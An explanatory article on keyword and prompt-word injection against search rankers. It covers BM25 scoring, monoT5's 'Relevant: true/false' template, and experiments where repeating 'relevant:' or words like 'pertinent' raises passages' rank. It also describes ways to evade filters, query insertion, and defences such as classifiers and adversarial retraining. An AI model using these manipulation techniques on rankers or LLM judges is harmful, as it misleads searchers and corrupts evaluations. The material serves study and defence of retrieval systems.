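# Keyword injection in search results: how added words raise a document's rank, and whether people notice

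## How search results are ranked and how added words change the ranking

Keyword injection is the practice of adding words to the title or text of a document so that a search system ranks it higher than its content deserves. Its oldest form, keyword stuffing, repeats words that searchers are likely to type, and website owners were already doing it in the 1990s. Many search systems now use neural networks, which learn from examples which texts answer which queries, and these respond to added words differently from formulas that count words. Researchers have therefore returned to keyword injection to measure how far it moves a document under newer systems and, more recently, whether people looking at the results notice anything.

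### Candidates first, then reordering

Research systems commonly rank documents in two stages, because running the most accurate model on every document in a large collection would take far too long. A fast first search goes through the whole collection and returns a list of candidates. A slower, more accurate model, the reranker, then rescores and reorders the candidates. In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) searched a collection of 8.8 million passages and used neural models to rerank only the first search's top 1,000 for each query. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, reranked the top 100.

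The second stage can greatly change which results appear at the top. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, built a search interface over a snapshot of English-language Wikipedia and tried the query "famous doctor". The first search matched the two words literally and put few relevant pages near the top. The reranker then reordered the first 100 results, and its top ten were mostly biographies.

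Adding words to a document can improve its position in the reranker's results only if the first search includes the document in the candidate list. Most experiments don't test this first stage. Parry and colleagues altered documents that had all reached the top 1,000 in their original form, and Tamber and Lin compared each altered passage directly with the 100 candidates. Their figures for rerankers cover only the second stage, so a complete search system could be harder to manipulate.

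Commercial engines are also more complicated than either laboratory set-up. An exhibit published by the U.S. Department of Justice from the antitrust case against Google describes the company's traditional ranking as being in the style of BM25, a standard word-counting formula, with learned components such as RankBrain and DeepRank added later. Another exhibit, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), reports that engineers crafted almost every other ranking signal by hand and can therefore analyse and adjust it. A single neural reranker has no separate hand-made signals to adjust in this way.

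### The BM25 formula

BM25 is the usual first search in these experiments. It grew out of work by Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others, and the Okapi search system at City University in London was the first to use it. The formula adds up one term for each word q of the query Q:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k1 + 1) / [ f(q, D) + k1 × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl) ]

Here f(q, D) is the number of times the word q occurs in document D, |D| is the length of the document in words, and avgdl is the average document length in the collection. The operator chooses k1 and b, often setting them to 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rarer words more weight. In a collection of a million documents, a common version of IDF is about 6.9 for a word that occurs in a thousand documents and 0.7 for a word that occurs in half of them.

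The term-frequency part, which is everything to the right of IDF, determines how much repeating a word adds to the score. For a document of average length, the expression that multiplies k1 in the denominator, (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl), equals 1, so the term-frequency part simplifies to f × 2.2 / (f + 1.2).

| Occurrences of the query word | Term-frequency part | Average gain per occurrence since the row above |
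|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.77 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| no limit | approaches 2.2 | approaches 0 |

Under BM25, the first occurrence of a query word adds more to a page's score than the next nine combined. If two query words are equally rare, a page that contains each of them once scores 2.0 and beats a page of the same length that contains one of them ten times. A keyword stuffer therefore gains more by covering many likely query words than by repeating one.

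The formula also corrects for length, since a long document will contain more of every word. Adding words that are not in the query therefore lowers a document's score. Suppose a document has 100 words, the average for its collection, and the query word occurs twice. The term-frequency part of its score is 1.38. Ten extra words that are not in the query raise the length to 110 and lower the figure to 1.34. If the ten extra words are all repetitions of the query word, the figure rises to 1.99, because the gain from repetition far outweighs the length penalty.

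When Parry and colleagues inserted words such as "relevant" and "true", which rarely occur in real queries, BM25 did not rank the documents higher for any group of words they tried. Adding "information" and "related" did not even incur a penalty, because their search software discards both as very common words before counting. BM25 therefore treated the altered document as identical to the original.

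### Cross-encoders and three kinds of injected text

BM25 cannot connect "physician" with "doctor", but neural models can. These models come in two main designs. A bi-encoder converts the query and the document separately into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and measures how close the vectors are. A search engine can compute the document vectors in advance, so this design is fast enough to search a whole collection. A cross-encoder takes the query and one document together as a single input and outputs a relevance score. Each word of the document can then affect how the model processes each word of the query, which improves accuracy. However, the model must run again for every query-document pair, so engineers reserve it for reranking.

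The shared input also creates a weakness. Some cross-encoders place the query and document in a template of ordinary words, such as "Query", "Document" and "Relevant" in monoT5, and the document's words interact with the template too. Parry and colleagues suspected that a document containing the template words or their synonyms could get a higher score.

Their idea adds a second kind of injected text to the traditional kind, keyword stuffing. Keyword stuffing uses query words, so whoever adds them has to guess what people will search for. The guess need not be exact. Tamber and Lin inserted the full query into unrelated passages in some tests and only its main words in others. Query words can help in both stages of the pipeline, but only for searches that contain them.

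Prompt words are words that appear in the ranker's input template or its output, such as "relevant" or "true". They aren't tied to any particular search, so adding them once might raise a document for all queries. Parry and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the template and output words but can't access the model's weights. An attacker may not need even that knowledge, because they found that prompt words also had an effect, though a weaker one, on neural rankers that have no worded template. In the first stage of ranking, however, prompt words only make the document longer.

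Instruction injection adds a sentence instructing a language model how to rank or grade the document. It works only on rankers that can follow instructions, which BM25 and ordinary cross-encoders cannot do. Parry and colleagues call their own method "prompt injection", which can be confusing because the term is also used for instruction injection. Their method adds prompt words, which are not instructions. A prompt word shifts the probability of the model's output in much the same way as any other word in the input, and it can do so even in a model that has never learned to follow instructions.

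The reranker's design may also change the effect of instructions. Tamber and Lin tested pointwise rerankers, which score each document separately. Pairwise and listwise rerankers compare two or more candidates at a time, so text in one document appears in the same input as competing documents.

### Measuring the effect

Two measures describe how an injection changes a document's rank. The success rate is the share of query-document pairs in which the rank improves, so an unchanged rank counts as a failure. The mean rank change is the old rank minus the new one, averaged over all pairs, so a positive number means that documents moved up on average.

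The mean rank change can be positive even when the success rate is low. Suppose one document climbs from 60th place to 20th and three others drop four places each. The mean rank change is (40 − 4 − 4 − 4) / 4 = +7, but the success rate is only 25%. Parry and colleagues report a milder case with the smallest version of monoT5, in which five repetitions of one prompt word moved passages up by 2.9 places on average in one test set, but improved the rank in only 41% of pairs.

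Averages of this kind also don't account for where in the list a result moves. A climb from 700th to 600th place makes no difference to a searcher, but a climb from 17th into the top five puts a result where searchers are likely to see it. Rezk and colleagues produced the second kind of climb in a search for "Tylenol". Tamber and Lin avoid the problem by counting how often an altered passage comes first or reaches the top five.

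A search provider cares more about the quality of the whole page, which is usually measured by nDCG@10, normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each result contributes its relevance grade divided by log2(rank + 1), so a document counts for less the lower it ranks. Dividing the sum by the sum for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a query has two relevant documents, each with a grade of 1. In first and second place they contribute 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, the maximum, and nDCG@10 is 1. If a stuffed page takes first place and pushes them down to second and third, they contribute 0.63 + 0.50 = 1.13, and the score falls to 0.69. If the stuffed page lands in third place, below both of them, the score stays at 1, so a manipulated result can appear near the top of the page without lowering the score.

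For the query "famous doctor", Rezk and colleagues calculated an nDCG of 0.09 for BM25 and 1 for the reranker. One of the researchers graded the top 100 results by hand. Two queries are too few to rate a ranker in general, but the scores show clearly enough how different the two lists looked to the people in the study.

### Keyword stuffing and the filters against it

Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) recount in *EMPRA* that spammers in the early days of web search repeatedly inserted query-related words into a page to raise it in the results. Because the method was simple, spam filters could detect it. By 2018, John Mueller of Google was calling keyword stuffing boring. In posts reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, he said that it had been popular in the 1990s, that search engines had had a lot of practice with it, and that a stuffed page could still contain enough of value to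 deserve a place in the index. On his account, search engines should discount the repeated words and rank the page on the rest of its content.

Outsiders cannot easily check how well this works. In *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important*, Google says it limits what it reveals about its systems because of spam. It also describes a game of cat and mouse in which analysts review pages by hand alongside other detection methods.

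Newer kinds of injection are harder to filter. One common approach measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, as it usually does to a jumble of repeated words. Tamber and Lin note that perplexity filters have caught some machine-optimised passages, but that attackers evade them by choosing words more carefully. Classifiers trained to tell altered text from normal text have done well mainly on the manipulations in their training data. Parry and colleagues point out that an attacker can also evade a word list by replacing a prompt word with a synonym or hiding it inside a longer word, where a neural model may still recognise it. Bigdeli and colleagues avoid crude repetition by generating fluent sentences that fit both the query and the surrounding text.

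Google's spam policies for web search define keyword stuffing as filling a page with keywords or numbers to try to manipulate rankings. Examples include blocks of text that list cities and regions, and words repeated so often that they sound unnatural. Separate rules forbid hidden text, such as white letters on a white background, and cloaking, which includes inserting keywords only when a search engine requests the page. Google enforces these policies with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. A site that breaks them may rank lower or disappear from the results.

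None of the examples involves prompt words. But the definition depends on the purpose of the added words, not on which words they are, so adding "relevant" and "true" to a page to raise its rank would plausibly break the rule. Attempts to influence AI-written answers certainly break it. Google added this clarification on 15 May 2026, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. Search Engine Land's comparison of the two versions shows that the earlier definition of spam mentioned only attempts to rank content highly.

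### What a searcher gets to see

A ranker may process a whole document, but before clicking on a result, a searcher sees only its title and snippet, the short extract under the title. If the injected words appear in neither, the searcher can't notice them until after clicking.

On Google, a page's owner does not fully control either one. According to Google's *Influencing your title links in search results*, an automated process builds the displayed title from several sources, including the page's title element, its headings, other prominent text, and the wording of links to the page. The process may replace a title that describes the page badly. In one of Google's examples, a title that lists giant stuffed animals, teddy bears and polar bears becomes "Stuffed animals". Google also warns site owners that repeating words in a title can make a result look spammy to Google and to users, which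 assumes that users notice the repetition.

In March 2026, Google was also testing AI-written replacements for headlines and other page titles. Jungco (2026), in *Google’s AI Is Rewriting Headlines*, reported that the company called the experiment limited and had not approved a wider release. 9to5Google quoted the company as saying any eventual launch would not use a generative model.

Google's *Control your snippets in search results* explains that the system takes snippets mainly from the page's content and favours the part that best relates to the query, so one page can have different snippets for different searches. Sometimes it uses the description that the site owner supplies in the page's code, though it is less likely to show a long string of keywords. Rewriting may remove injected keywords from a title before anyone sees them. But a passage full of query words seems to match the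 query well, so the system may choose it as the snippet. Prompt words don't match the query in this way and would tend to appear only if they were next to text that did.

Studies of whether people notice injected words usually control whether those words are visible. Rezk and colleagues put theirs in both the title and the snippet, where participants could read them. A live search engine might have hidden some of the words, so in this respect participants had a better chance of noticing them than they would have had in ordinary use.

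Even when the injected words are visible, "noticing" them can mean several things, including seeing that the text is odd and realizing that someone planted it. In a note from one of the workshops that Rezk and colleagues ran, the writer said that a snippet read strangely and kept mentioning the same brand, but suspected a "hallucinated result", an error by the machine.

People may also find a result out of place without paying any attention to its wording, as often happens with weak rankers. When the participants saw the poor BM25 results for "famous doctor", they criticised them freely and mostly blamed the mechanical limits of keyword matching. No one had tampered with that list, and the participants had no reason to think anyone had. Conversely, a page stuffed with keywords may not seem out of place if it is about the right subject.

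Inferring manipulation goes further than noticing something strange, because people must suppose that somebody altered the page to raise its rank. Another workshop note contained such a suspicion, that the person whose biography had appeared was staging a publicity stunt. Both this note and the one about the strange snippet came after the facilitators had asked several times for a closer look. Such remarks mean more when they are unprompted. Prompting tests whether people can find a flaw once they are searching for one, and it also invites suspicion of unaltered results. To separate detection from general wariness, a study must also show people unaltered results and count how often they suspect those.

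## The words "relevant" and "true" in the monoT5 reranker

Whether people notice an injected word matters only if the word changes the document's rank. For prompt words, most of the evidence comes from an experiment that Parry and colleagues published in March 2024. The experiment mainly targeted monoT5, an older reranker from 2020.

### How monoT5 scores a passage

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, built monoT5 from T5, a general language model that takes one text as input and writes another as output. For each candidate passage, the reranker receives a single line:

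Query: q Document: d Relevant:

The searcher's query replaces q and the passage replaces d. The line stops after "Relevant:", and the model supplies the next word. Nogueira and colleagues trained it to continue with "true" for a relevant passage and "false" for any other, using about 500,000 pairs of a Bing query and a relevant passage, together with non-relevant passages.

A bare "true" or "false" would leave hundreds of passages tied, so monoT5 uses the numbers behind the word. Before T5 writes a word, it computes a value called a logit for every entry in its vocabulary, and entries with higher logits are more likely to come next. monoT5 takes the logits of "true" and "false", ignores all the others, and turns the two into a probability:

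score = exp(z_true) / [exp(z_true) + exp(z_false)]

The score depends only on the difference between the logits of "true" and "false". If they are equal, the score is 0.5. If the logit of "true" is 2 lower, it is 0.12. An added word therefore raises a passage's score whenever it raises the logit of "true" more than the logit of "false", whatever the word means. Nogueira and colleagues found this formula by trial and error. When they ranked passages by the logit of "true" alone, or calculated its probability over the whole vocabulary, the quality of the results fell almost to zero.

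T5 processes the whole line together, so text in the document can affect how the model represents the template. In each encoder layer, a mechanism called attention recalculates the representation of every token (a word or part of a word) as a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the line. BERT-based cross-encoders separate the query from the document with a special marker, but monoT5 uses ordinary words and colons, which a document may also contain. Including "relevant:" in a passage therefore affects how the model represents the query, the rest of the passage and the template's own "Relevant:" at the end. The model computes both logits from these representations.

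### The flea example

Parry and colleagues illustrate the weakness with the query "How long do fleas live?" and a passage of two short sentences. The passage states that fleas live a long time and then advertises flea remedies, so it touches on the question without really answering it. They altered the passage in three ways, none of which adds a fact about fleas. The last column of the table gives the gap between the logits that each score implies.

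| Version of the passage | Score | z_true − z_false |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.11 | −2.1 |
| The template's label and a favourable answer placed in front | 0.25 | −1.1 |
| "True" repeated in front | 0.46 | −0.2 |
| Passage reworded to include "true" and "relevant" | 0.33 | −0.7 |

Repeating one word quadrupled the score, from 0.11 to 0.46. All four scores are below 0.5, so "false" remained the more likely continuation each time. But a reranker uses the scores only to put passages in order, so the passage now ranks above every competitor that scored between those two values. The example doesn't show how many competitors that would be.

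Parry and colleagues call the version with the label and answer a "preemption" attack. They suggest that it works because a language model's output tends not to contradict the text it has already processed, so monoT5 would repeat the answer given in the passage.

### The full experiment

The test queries came from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a series of public evaluations of search systems in which human assessors grade the results. BM25 retrieved the top 1,000 passages for each query. Parry and colleagues then altered one passage at a time, left the others unchanged, and recorded how far it moved in monoT5's ranking. They inserted each word or phrase between one and five times, at the start, at the end or at a random place. This gave 15 combinations of count and position, and their tables give the most favourable one for each phrase and model.

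To check whether any added word would have the same effect, they compared the prompt words with control words that take up as many tokens. "Information:" stands in for "relevant:", and "bar" and "baz", which programmers use as meaningless placeholders, stand in for "true". They also tried synonyms of "relevant" and related forms such as "relevancy" and "irrelevant". The table shows the mean rank change for the 2019 queries on four sizes of monoT5, with the success rate in brackets. The largest model has 3 billion parameters.

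| Added text | Small | Base | Large | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relevant: | +12.8 (50%) | +63.6 (78%) | +14.8 (56%) | −4.3 (38%) |
| relevant: true | +5.4 (48%) | +31.1 (64%) | +4.7 (52%) | −5.1 (39%) |
| relevant: false | +4.2 (47%) | +47.4 (71%) | +9.0 (48%) | −3.1 (41%) |
| relevant: bar | +2.5 (48%) | +32.0 (62%) | −5.7 (36%) | +15.1 (53%) |
| information: | +111.7 (87%) | +57.4 (77%) | −4.3 (36%) | +6.2 (50%) |
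| important | −1.7 (36%) | −5.2 (26%) | +0.8 (43%) | +42.3 (72%) |

In the best-known result, for monoT5-base, adding "relevant:" five times at the start of a passage raised it by 63.6 places on average, and 78% of passages improved. On the 3B model, none of the 15 settings for the same word raised the average rank for the 2019 queries. The smallest average drop, 4.3 places, came from inserting the word once at a random place.

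The pattern was similar for the 2020 queries. "Relevant:" raised passages 51.2 places on the base model, and the control word "information:" raised them 106.7 places on the small one. The effects were therefore consistent across query sets but varied with model size. "Information:" is the most powerful phrase in the table on the small model, but it slightly lowers passages' rank on the large one. "Important" has almost no effect on the three smaller models but raises passages 42.3 places on the 3B model. The largest model is therefore also vulnerable, though to a different word, and the experiment tested only a short list of words.

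Parry and colleagues mark nearly all these changes as statistically significant, including some of less than one place. This means little here because the test covers so many pairs of query and passage that it will detect differences too small to matter. The 2019 set's 43 queries make up to 43,000 pairs. The size of the change and the success rate are better guides.

### Whether monoT5 copies the answer

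On the base monoT5 model, adding "true" to passages lowered their average rank by 9.1 places even in its best setting, and improved the rank of only 22% of them. Adding "false" lowered the average rank by 0.8 places. If monoT5 repeated an answer it found in the passage, "true" should have raised the rank.

The copying explanation also predicts that "relevant: true" will help a passage and "relevant: false" will hurt it. On the base model, both phrases raised passages, "relevant: false" by 47.4 places and "relevant: true" by 31.1. Replacing "true" with the placeholder "bar" barely changed the gain, to 32.0 places, so "true" seems to have contributed nothing as an answer. "Relevant:" alone raised passages more than any of these combinations, and even "irrelevant" raised them by 30.5 places.

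Parry and colleagues write that "relevant: false" did better than "relevant: true" in all cases. But in their table, "relevant: true" did better on the small model, by 1.2 places in 2019 and 0.3 in 2020. Those margins are too narrow to support the copying explanation.

The averages don't rule out copying in some cases. About one passage in five improved when "true" was added once at a random place, and the flea passage may react in the same unusual way. But it is one passage and one query, chosen to illustrate an idea, so it is much weaker evidence of how monoT5 generally behaves than tens of thousands of pairs that point the other way.

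### Other possible explanations

Training may have weakened the link between the output word "true" and its ordinary meaning. Nogueira and colleagues tested this link by training T5-base with different pairs of output words. They measured the results by MRR@10, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, counting zero if the top ten has none.

| Word for relevant / not relevant | 2,000 training examples | All training data |
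|---|---|---|
| true / false | 0.238 | 0.355 |
| false / true | 0.222 | 0.340 |
| hot / cold | 0.205 | 0.353 |
| apple / orange | 0.217 | 0.358 |
| hot / orange | 0.202 | 0.351 |

With little training data, "true" and "false" worked best, which suggests that T5 was using what it had learned about those words in pretraining. With all the data, "apple" and "orange" worked just as well, so a fully trained monoT5 may use "true" largely as an arbitrary code for a relevant passage. If so, there is no strong reason why the word "true" in a passage should make the model more likely to output "true". The words' meanings may still have some effect, since the reversed pair gave the lowest score in the last column.

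The form of the added text may matter as well as its meaning. "Relevant:" and "information:" both look like the field labels in monoT5's template, and a label at the start of a passage might change how the model divides up the line. Parry and colleagues lean towards an explanation of this kind, because the control words had large effects on monoT5 but generally not on rankers without a worded template. This can't fully explain the results, because "irrelevant" also produced a large gain, even though it has no colon and doesn't resemble a label in the template. Comparing "relevant" with and without the colon would help to show whether the form matters, but the tables don't include that comparison.

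Rerankers without template words are also sensitive to particular words for no obvious reason. In *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022) used full access to a BERT reranker's parameters to search, separately for each query, for the words that would move documents furthest. The same words kept turning up for unrelated queries, although they had expected little overlap. "Acceptable" pushed documents down for many different queries, while "tornadoes" and "hurricane" pushed them up. Adding the five most frequent demoting words to the top-ranked documents lowered them by an average of 83 places in a list of 100.

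Wang and colleagues found that the words that raised documents were not common in the collection and had no strong statistical link to the relevance labels. This is evidence against the explanation that the model learned a coincidence from how often such words appeared in relevant or non-relevant documents during training. They left the cause open. Their search could read the model's parameters, an advantage that Parry and colleagues deliberately gave up, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable. But query-independent words recurred in their results, which shows that a ranker can have this weakness even without a template for the added words to imitate.

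A word probably has a larger effect, whether good or bad, at the start of a document. Wang and colleagues found their BERT model most sensitive to changes there. For monoT5, Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024), in *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*, inserted whole pieces of text into passages from a list of 100. Text taken from passages for other queries lowered the rank by 9.1 places at the start and 1.9 at the end. Text relevant to the query raised it by 18.1 places at the start and 15.9 at the end. The larger effect at the start fits the finding that "relevant:" worked best there on the base model, but it doesn't explain why the word helps at all when unrelated text in the same place normally lowers the rank.

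Research on how cross-encoders work internally has so far explained the effect of query words better than that of prompt words. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) traces how a BERT-based cross-encoder computes a version of BM25 based on meaning. Some components measure how closely document words match each query word, and later components add up the matches, giving rarer words more weight. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) says understanding of these models is growing rapidly but calls for a more complete account. A circuit that matches document words to query words can explain why keyword stuffing works, but it doesn't clearly explain what effect "relevant:" would have in a passage about fleas.

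The differences between model sizes are the hardest finding to explain with a single cause. All four versions use the same template and output words but respond to different injected words. Most plausibly, each model acquires some accidental sensitivities during training, which the template and the start position then strengthen or weaken. One could test this by training several copies of the same model with different templates and output words and checking whether the effective prompt words change with them.

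### Effects on other rankers

Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on three neural rankers that don't use a template containing words. Electra is a cross-encoder related to BERT. TAS-B and ColBERT are bi-encoders; TAS-B stores one vector per passage, while ColBERT stores one for every token and matches each query token to the closest of them. The figures are again mean rank changes for 2019, with success rates in brackets.

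| Added text | monoT5-base | Electra | TAS-B | ColBERT | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| relevant: | +63.6 (78%) | +6.9 (56%) | +4.7 (50%) | +5.3 (49%) | −22.0 (0%) |
| pertinent | −4.7 (41%) | +30.1 (77%) | +15.4 (56%) | −1.0 (24%) | −22.0 (0%) |
| significant | +11.3 (55%) | +27.1 (75%) | +10.8 (65%) | +2.0 (42%) | −22.0 (0%) |
| important | −5.2 (26%) | +25.6 (78%) | +4.7 (49%) | +1.7 (36%) | −22.0 (0%) |

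"Relevant:" has only a small effect outside monoT5, but synonyms that don't help a passage on monoT5-base have a strong effect on Electra. "Pertinent" raised 77% of passages on Electra, almost the same share as "relevant:" on monoT5, although the average rise in rank was only half as large. The best position also differed, usually the end of the passage for Electra and mostly the start for monoT5-base. Someone who doesn't know which neural ranker a search engine uses could therefore still gain from adding such words, but couldn't be sure which to choose or where to put them.

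ColBERT was affected least, which Parry and colleagues attribute to its matching method. It keeps only the best match for each query token, so it can ignore an added word that matches nothing in the query.

In BM25's ranking, adding a single word such as "pertinent" lowered a passage by 22.0 places, and adding a two-word phrase such as "relevant: false" lowered it by 41.1. In a complete search system, a drop that large could push a passage off the candidate list, so the reranker would never score it.

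### What happens near the top of the list

The averages barely reflect changes in the first few results, because a passage in eighth place can climb only seven places, while one in 700th place can climb 699. If an injection lifted each of the top ten passages to first place, those passages would gain 4.5 places on average, but the mean over all 1,000 would rise by only 0.045. A mean gain of 63.6 places must therefore come almost entirely from lower down. The same figure would result if the bottom 900 passages each rose by about 71 places and none entered the top five.

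Parry and colleagues found that monoT5 was less sensitive to added words when a passage already ranked high. Five repetitions of "relevant" moved passages in the first 200 places less than passages between 500th and 700th place, whether they rose or fell. They suggest that extra words make little difference once the model has scored a passage as relevant.

The distribution of scores may also contribute. Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly note that monoT5's scores form two clusters because the model learned to choose between two words. Most of the 1,000 candidates for a query are not relevant, so their scores probably cluster near zero. A tiny increase there could move a passage above dozens of others but still leave it far from the first page.

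Tests with rewritten passages come closer to what a searcher would see, because they covered only passages down to 100th place. Parry and colleagues asked two language models, ChatGPT and the smaller Alpaca, either to work prompt words into a paraphrase of each passage or to add a summary sentence containing such words at the front. On monoT5-base, ChatGPT's paraphrases gained 3.0 places on average in 2019 and raised the rank of 56% of passages. The other methods gained between 1.9 and 2.9 places. These gains can't be compared directly with the figure of 63.6, because the lists were a tenth as long.

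The most direct evidence about the first page of results is nDCG@10, which Parry and colleagues calculated for two extreme cases. In the worst case, all the non-relevant passages and none of the relevant ones contain injected words. In the best case, only the relevant passages contain them. Each altered passage received whichever injection moved it furthest.

| Ranker, 2019 queries | Worst case | Original | Best case |
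|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Electra | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| TAS-B | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| ColBERT | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| BM25 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The worst case assumes that the owners of all the non-relevant passages act at once and that each knows the best injection for their passage. Even then, monoT5's score fell by only 0.03 and stayed far above BM25's. For the 2020 queries, the worst case was 0.64, and the best case was 0.08 higher. The words tested would therefore probably do only modest damage to an average results page. But nDCG@10 is averaged over queries, so the results for an individual query could still be much worse.

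A difference of 0.03 matters more to researchers who compare rankers. monoT5 led TAS-B by only 0.01 on the original passages, so manipulation aimed at monoT5 alone would have put it behind. Parry and colleagues also compare the 0.08 spread in 2020 with the gain of about 0.08 that BERT brought to passage ranking. This comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because BERT's gain was in a different measure, MRR, and the 0.08 spread is the distance between two extremes, not the loss from normal conditions.

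None of these figures gives the share of altered passages that enter the top five from, say, 20th or 50th place.

### Filters, new templates and retraining

Parry and colleagues left defences to future work. A filter for passages that start with "relevant:" would be easy to build and would stop the most effective injection against monoT5-base. It would not stop injections of "important" against the 3B model, and a search engine can't remove such a common word from every page without damaging legitimate text.

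A more flexible filter uses a second model to detect promotional text. Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly trained a classifier to do this and combined its output with the ranker's relevance score, which avoided retraining the ranker. They applied the classifier to a few words at a time, using a sliding window, because relevant text nearby can mask an unwanted sentence. For existing promotional sentences placed after the most relevant part of a passage, the window raised accuracy from 55% on whole passages to 94%. The classifier missed about half of the advertisements that GPT-3.5 had written to suit the passage, and its accuracy in that test was 71%.

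The filter still improved the ranking, raising monoT5's nDCG@10 from 0.51 to 0.61 when passages ended with GPT-3.5's advertisements. But this classifier was trained on examples of propaganda and detects promotion. A version for prompt words would need different training examples, and its designers would have to decide when a word like "significant" is suspicious.

Changing the template removes the words that an attacker would try to imitate. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2022) had already made part of this change in *RankT5*, though their aim was to train T5 directly to rank documents. They dropped "Relevant:" from the end of the input and found that this did not affect the results. They also stopped using "true" and "false". One version takes its score from the logit of an otherwise unused vocabulary entry, and another does not output words at all. Search providers can therefore drop these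 words without losing accuracy.

It is less certain whether that would prevent manipulation. Zhuang and colleagues kept the labels "Query:" and "Document:", and they tested ranking quality, not resistance to added words. Electra has no worded template, yet adding "pertinent" still moved passages up 30 places in its rankings, so a new template might make the effective words harder to guess without making the model insensitive to them.

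Retraining goes further, because it can teach a model that added text should not raise a score. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tried this on a reranker built from Qwen3-0.6B, a newer language model with 600 million parameters. During training, they created an altered copy of each passage and added a penalty whenever the copy scored higher than the original. In simplified form, with s for the score, d for the original, d′ for the altered copy and w for the strength of the training, the penalty is:

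w × [max(0, s(q, d′) − s(q, d))]²

The penalty is zero unless the altered copy scores higher, in which case it grows with the square of the difference in scores. For insertions of the query itself, a related rule requires that an altered non-relevant passage not outscore a relevant one.

Retraining worked well against the insertions the model had trained on. Adding an unrelated sentence to a highly relevant passage raised its score in 21.1% of attempts before retraining and 0.2% afterwards. Adding the query to a non-relevant passage put that passage in first place in 3.08% of attempts before retraining and 0.03% afterwards. Average ranking quality on ordinary queries rose slightly, from 61.5 to 61.9 on a scale of 100.

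The protection did not extend to other kinds of manipulation. The retrained reranker became slightly easier to fool by swapping individual words, and training against small edits to letters and words gave no protection against inserted sentences. Tamber and colleagues did not test inserted prompt words. Like inserted sentences, these are new text, but they are single words repeated several times, so a developer would probably need to include them in the training examples.

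Results from a related task suggest that such training can work even for very short additions. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines language models that decide whether an answer to a question is correct. GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time, while specially trained judges accepted almost none. This is encouraging for rerankers, but the study didn't test them, since its models grade answers and don't rank passages.

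### Newer rerankers

Later studies have mostly tested other kinds of added text, and none seems to have repeated the prompt-word experiment directly on a current reranker. Rezk and colleagues used monoT5 for the "famous doctor" search in their workshops, and parts of its design remain in use elsewhere. According to *HLTCOE at TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), the most effective system in a 2022 evaluation of search across languages was a reranker with 13 billion parameters that scores documents by the probabilities of "true" and "false", and the 2024 work also included it. Its size does not guarantee that it resists added words, given how the 3B model reacted to "important". Tamber and Lin also found that monoT5-large was not consistently more robust than monoT5-base to injected query words.

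Other designs use a different template but still compute the score from the logits of answer words. *Lychee-Reranker* (2026) describes a model that encodes the document before adding the query and instruction, then computes its score from the logits of "yes" and "no". Injected words can't affect how the model encodes the template and query at the first stage, but they can still affect the score, because the second stage combines the stored document with the query and instruction. "True" would have no special role in this model, but some other word might.

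The evidence that newer rerankers remain vulnerable to keyword stuffing is firmer. *From Association to Causation* (2026) reports a test of BGE-reranker-v2-m3, a cross-encoder with 568 million parameters, on eight themes. Each theme had one passage that contained the answer and two that were stuffed with topic words. The stuffed passages had an average rank of 2.06, ahead of 2.63 for the passages with the answer. The test was small, and weakness to topic words is different from weakness to prompt words. Larger language models that follow written instructions have a third weakness, which *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) examines. The 2024 figures for prompt words cover monoT5 and three other neural rankers of its generation, so anyone who runs a newer model would have to test it with words from its own template.

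## Query words inserted into passages that do not answer the query

A ranker should respond to query words. A passage that mentions fleas is more likely to answer a question about fleas than one that doesn't, whereas the word "relevant" gives no information about a passage's subject. Responding to query words is a weakness only when it raises the rank of a passage that lacks the answer. Tamber and Lin measured this effect most thoroughly in *Illusions of Relevance*, which they released in January 2025 and later revised.

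### Two ways to alter a passage

Tamber and Lin tested two manipulations. Query insertion adds the search query, or only its main words, to a passage on another subject. Sentence insertion adds an unrelated sentence to a passage that does answer the query. For example, suppose someone searches for "how to remove candle wax from a tablecloth".

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Unrelated passage | The museum opens at ten on weekdays. Visitors can leave their coats in the hall. |
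| After query insertion | How to remove candle wax from a tablecloth. The museum opens at ten on weekdays. Visitors can leave their coats in the hall. |
| Relevant passage | Let the wax harden and scrape it off with a blunt knife. Then iron the cloth between sheets of paper. |
| After sentence insertion | Let the wax harden and scrape it off with a blunt knife. Then iron the cloth between sheets of paper. The museum opens at ten on weekdays. |

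Query insertion adds what looks like a heading to text about a museum, and the reader learns nothing about wax. With sentence insertion, the reader still gets the full answer, plus a stray sentence that could be a leftover from the web page's layout. That sentence is harmless here, but it could equally be an advertisement or a false claim.

The main tests used the 97 queries from the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning tracks. Tamber and Lin drew unrelated passages at random from MS MARCO, the collection of 8.8 million web passages searched in these tracks. For sentence insertion, they started from the passage that the model under test scored highest.

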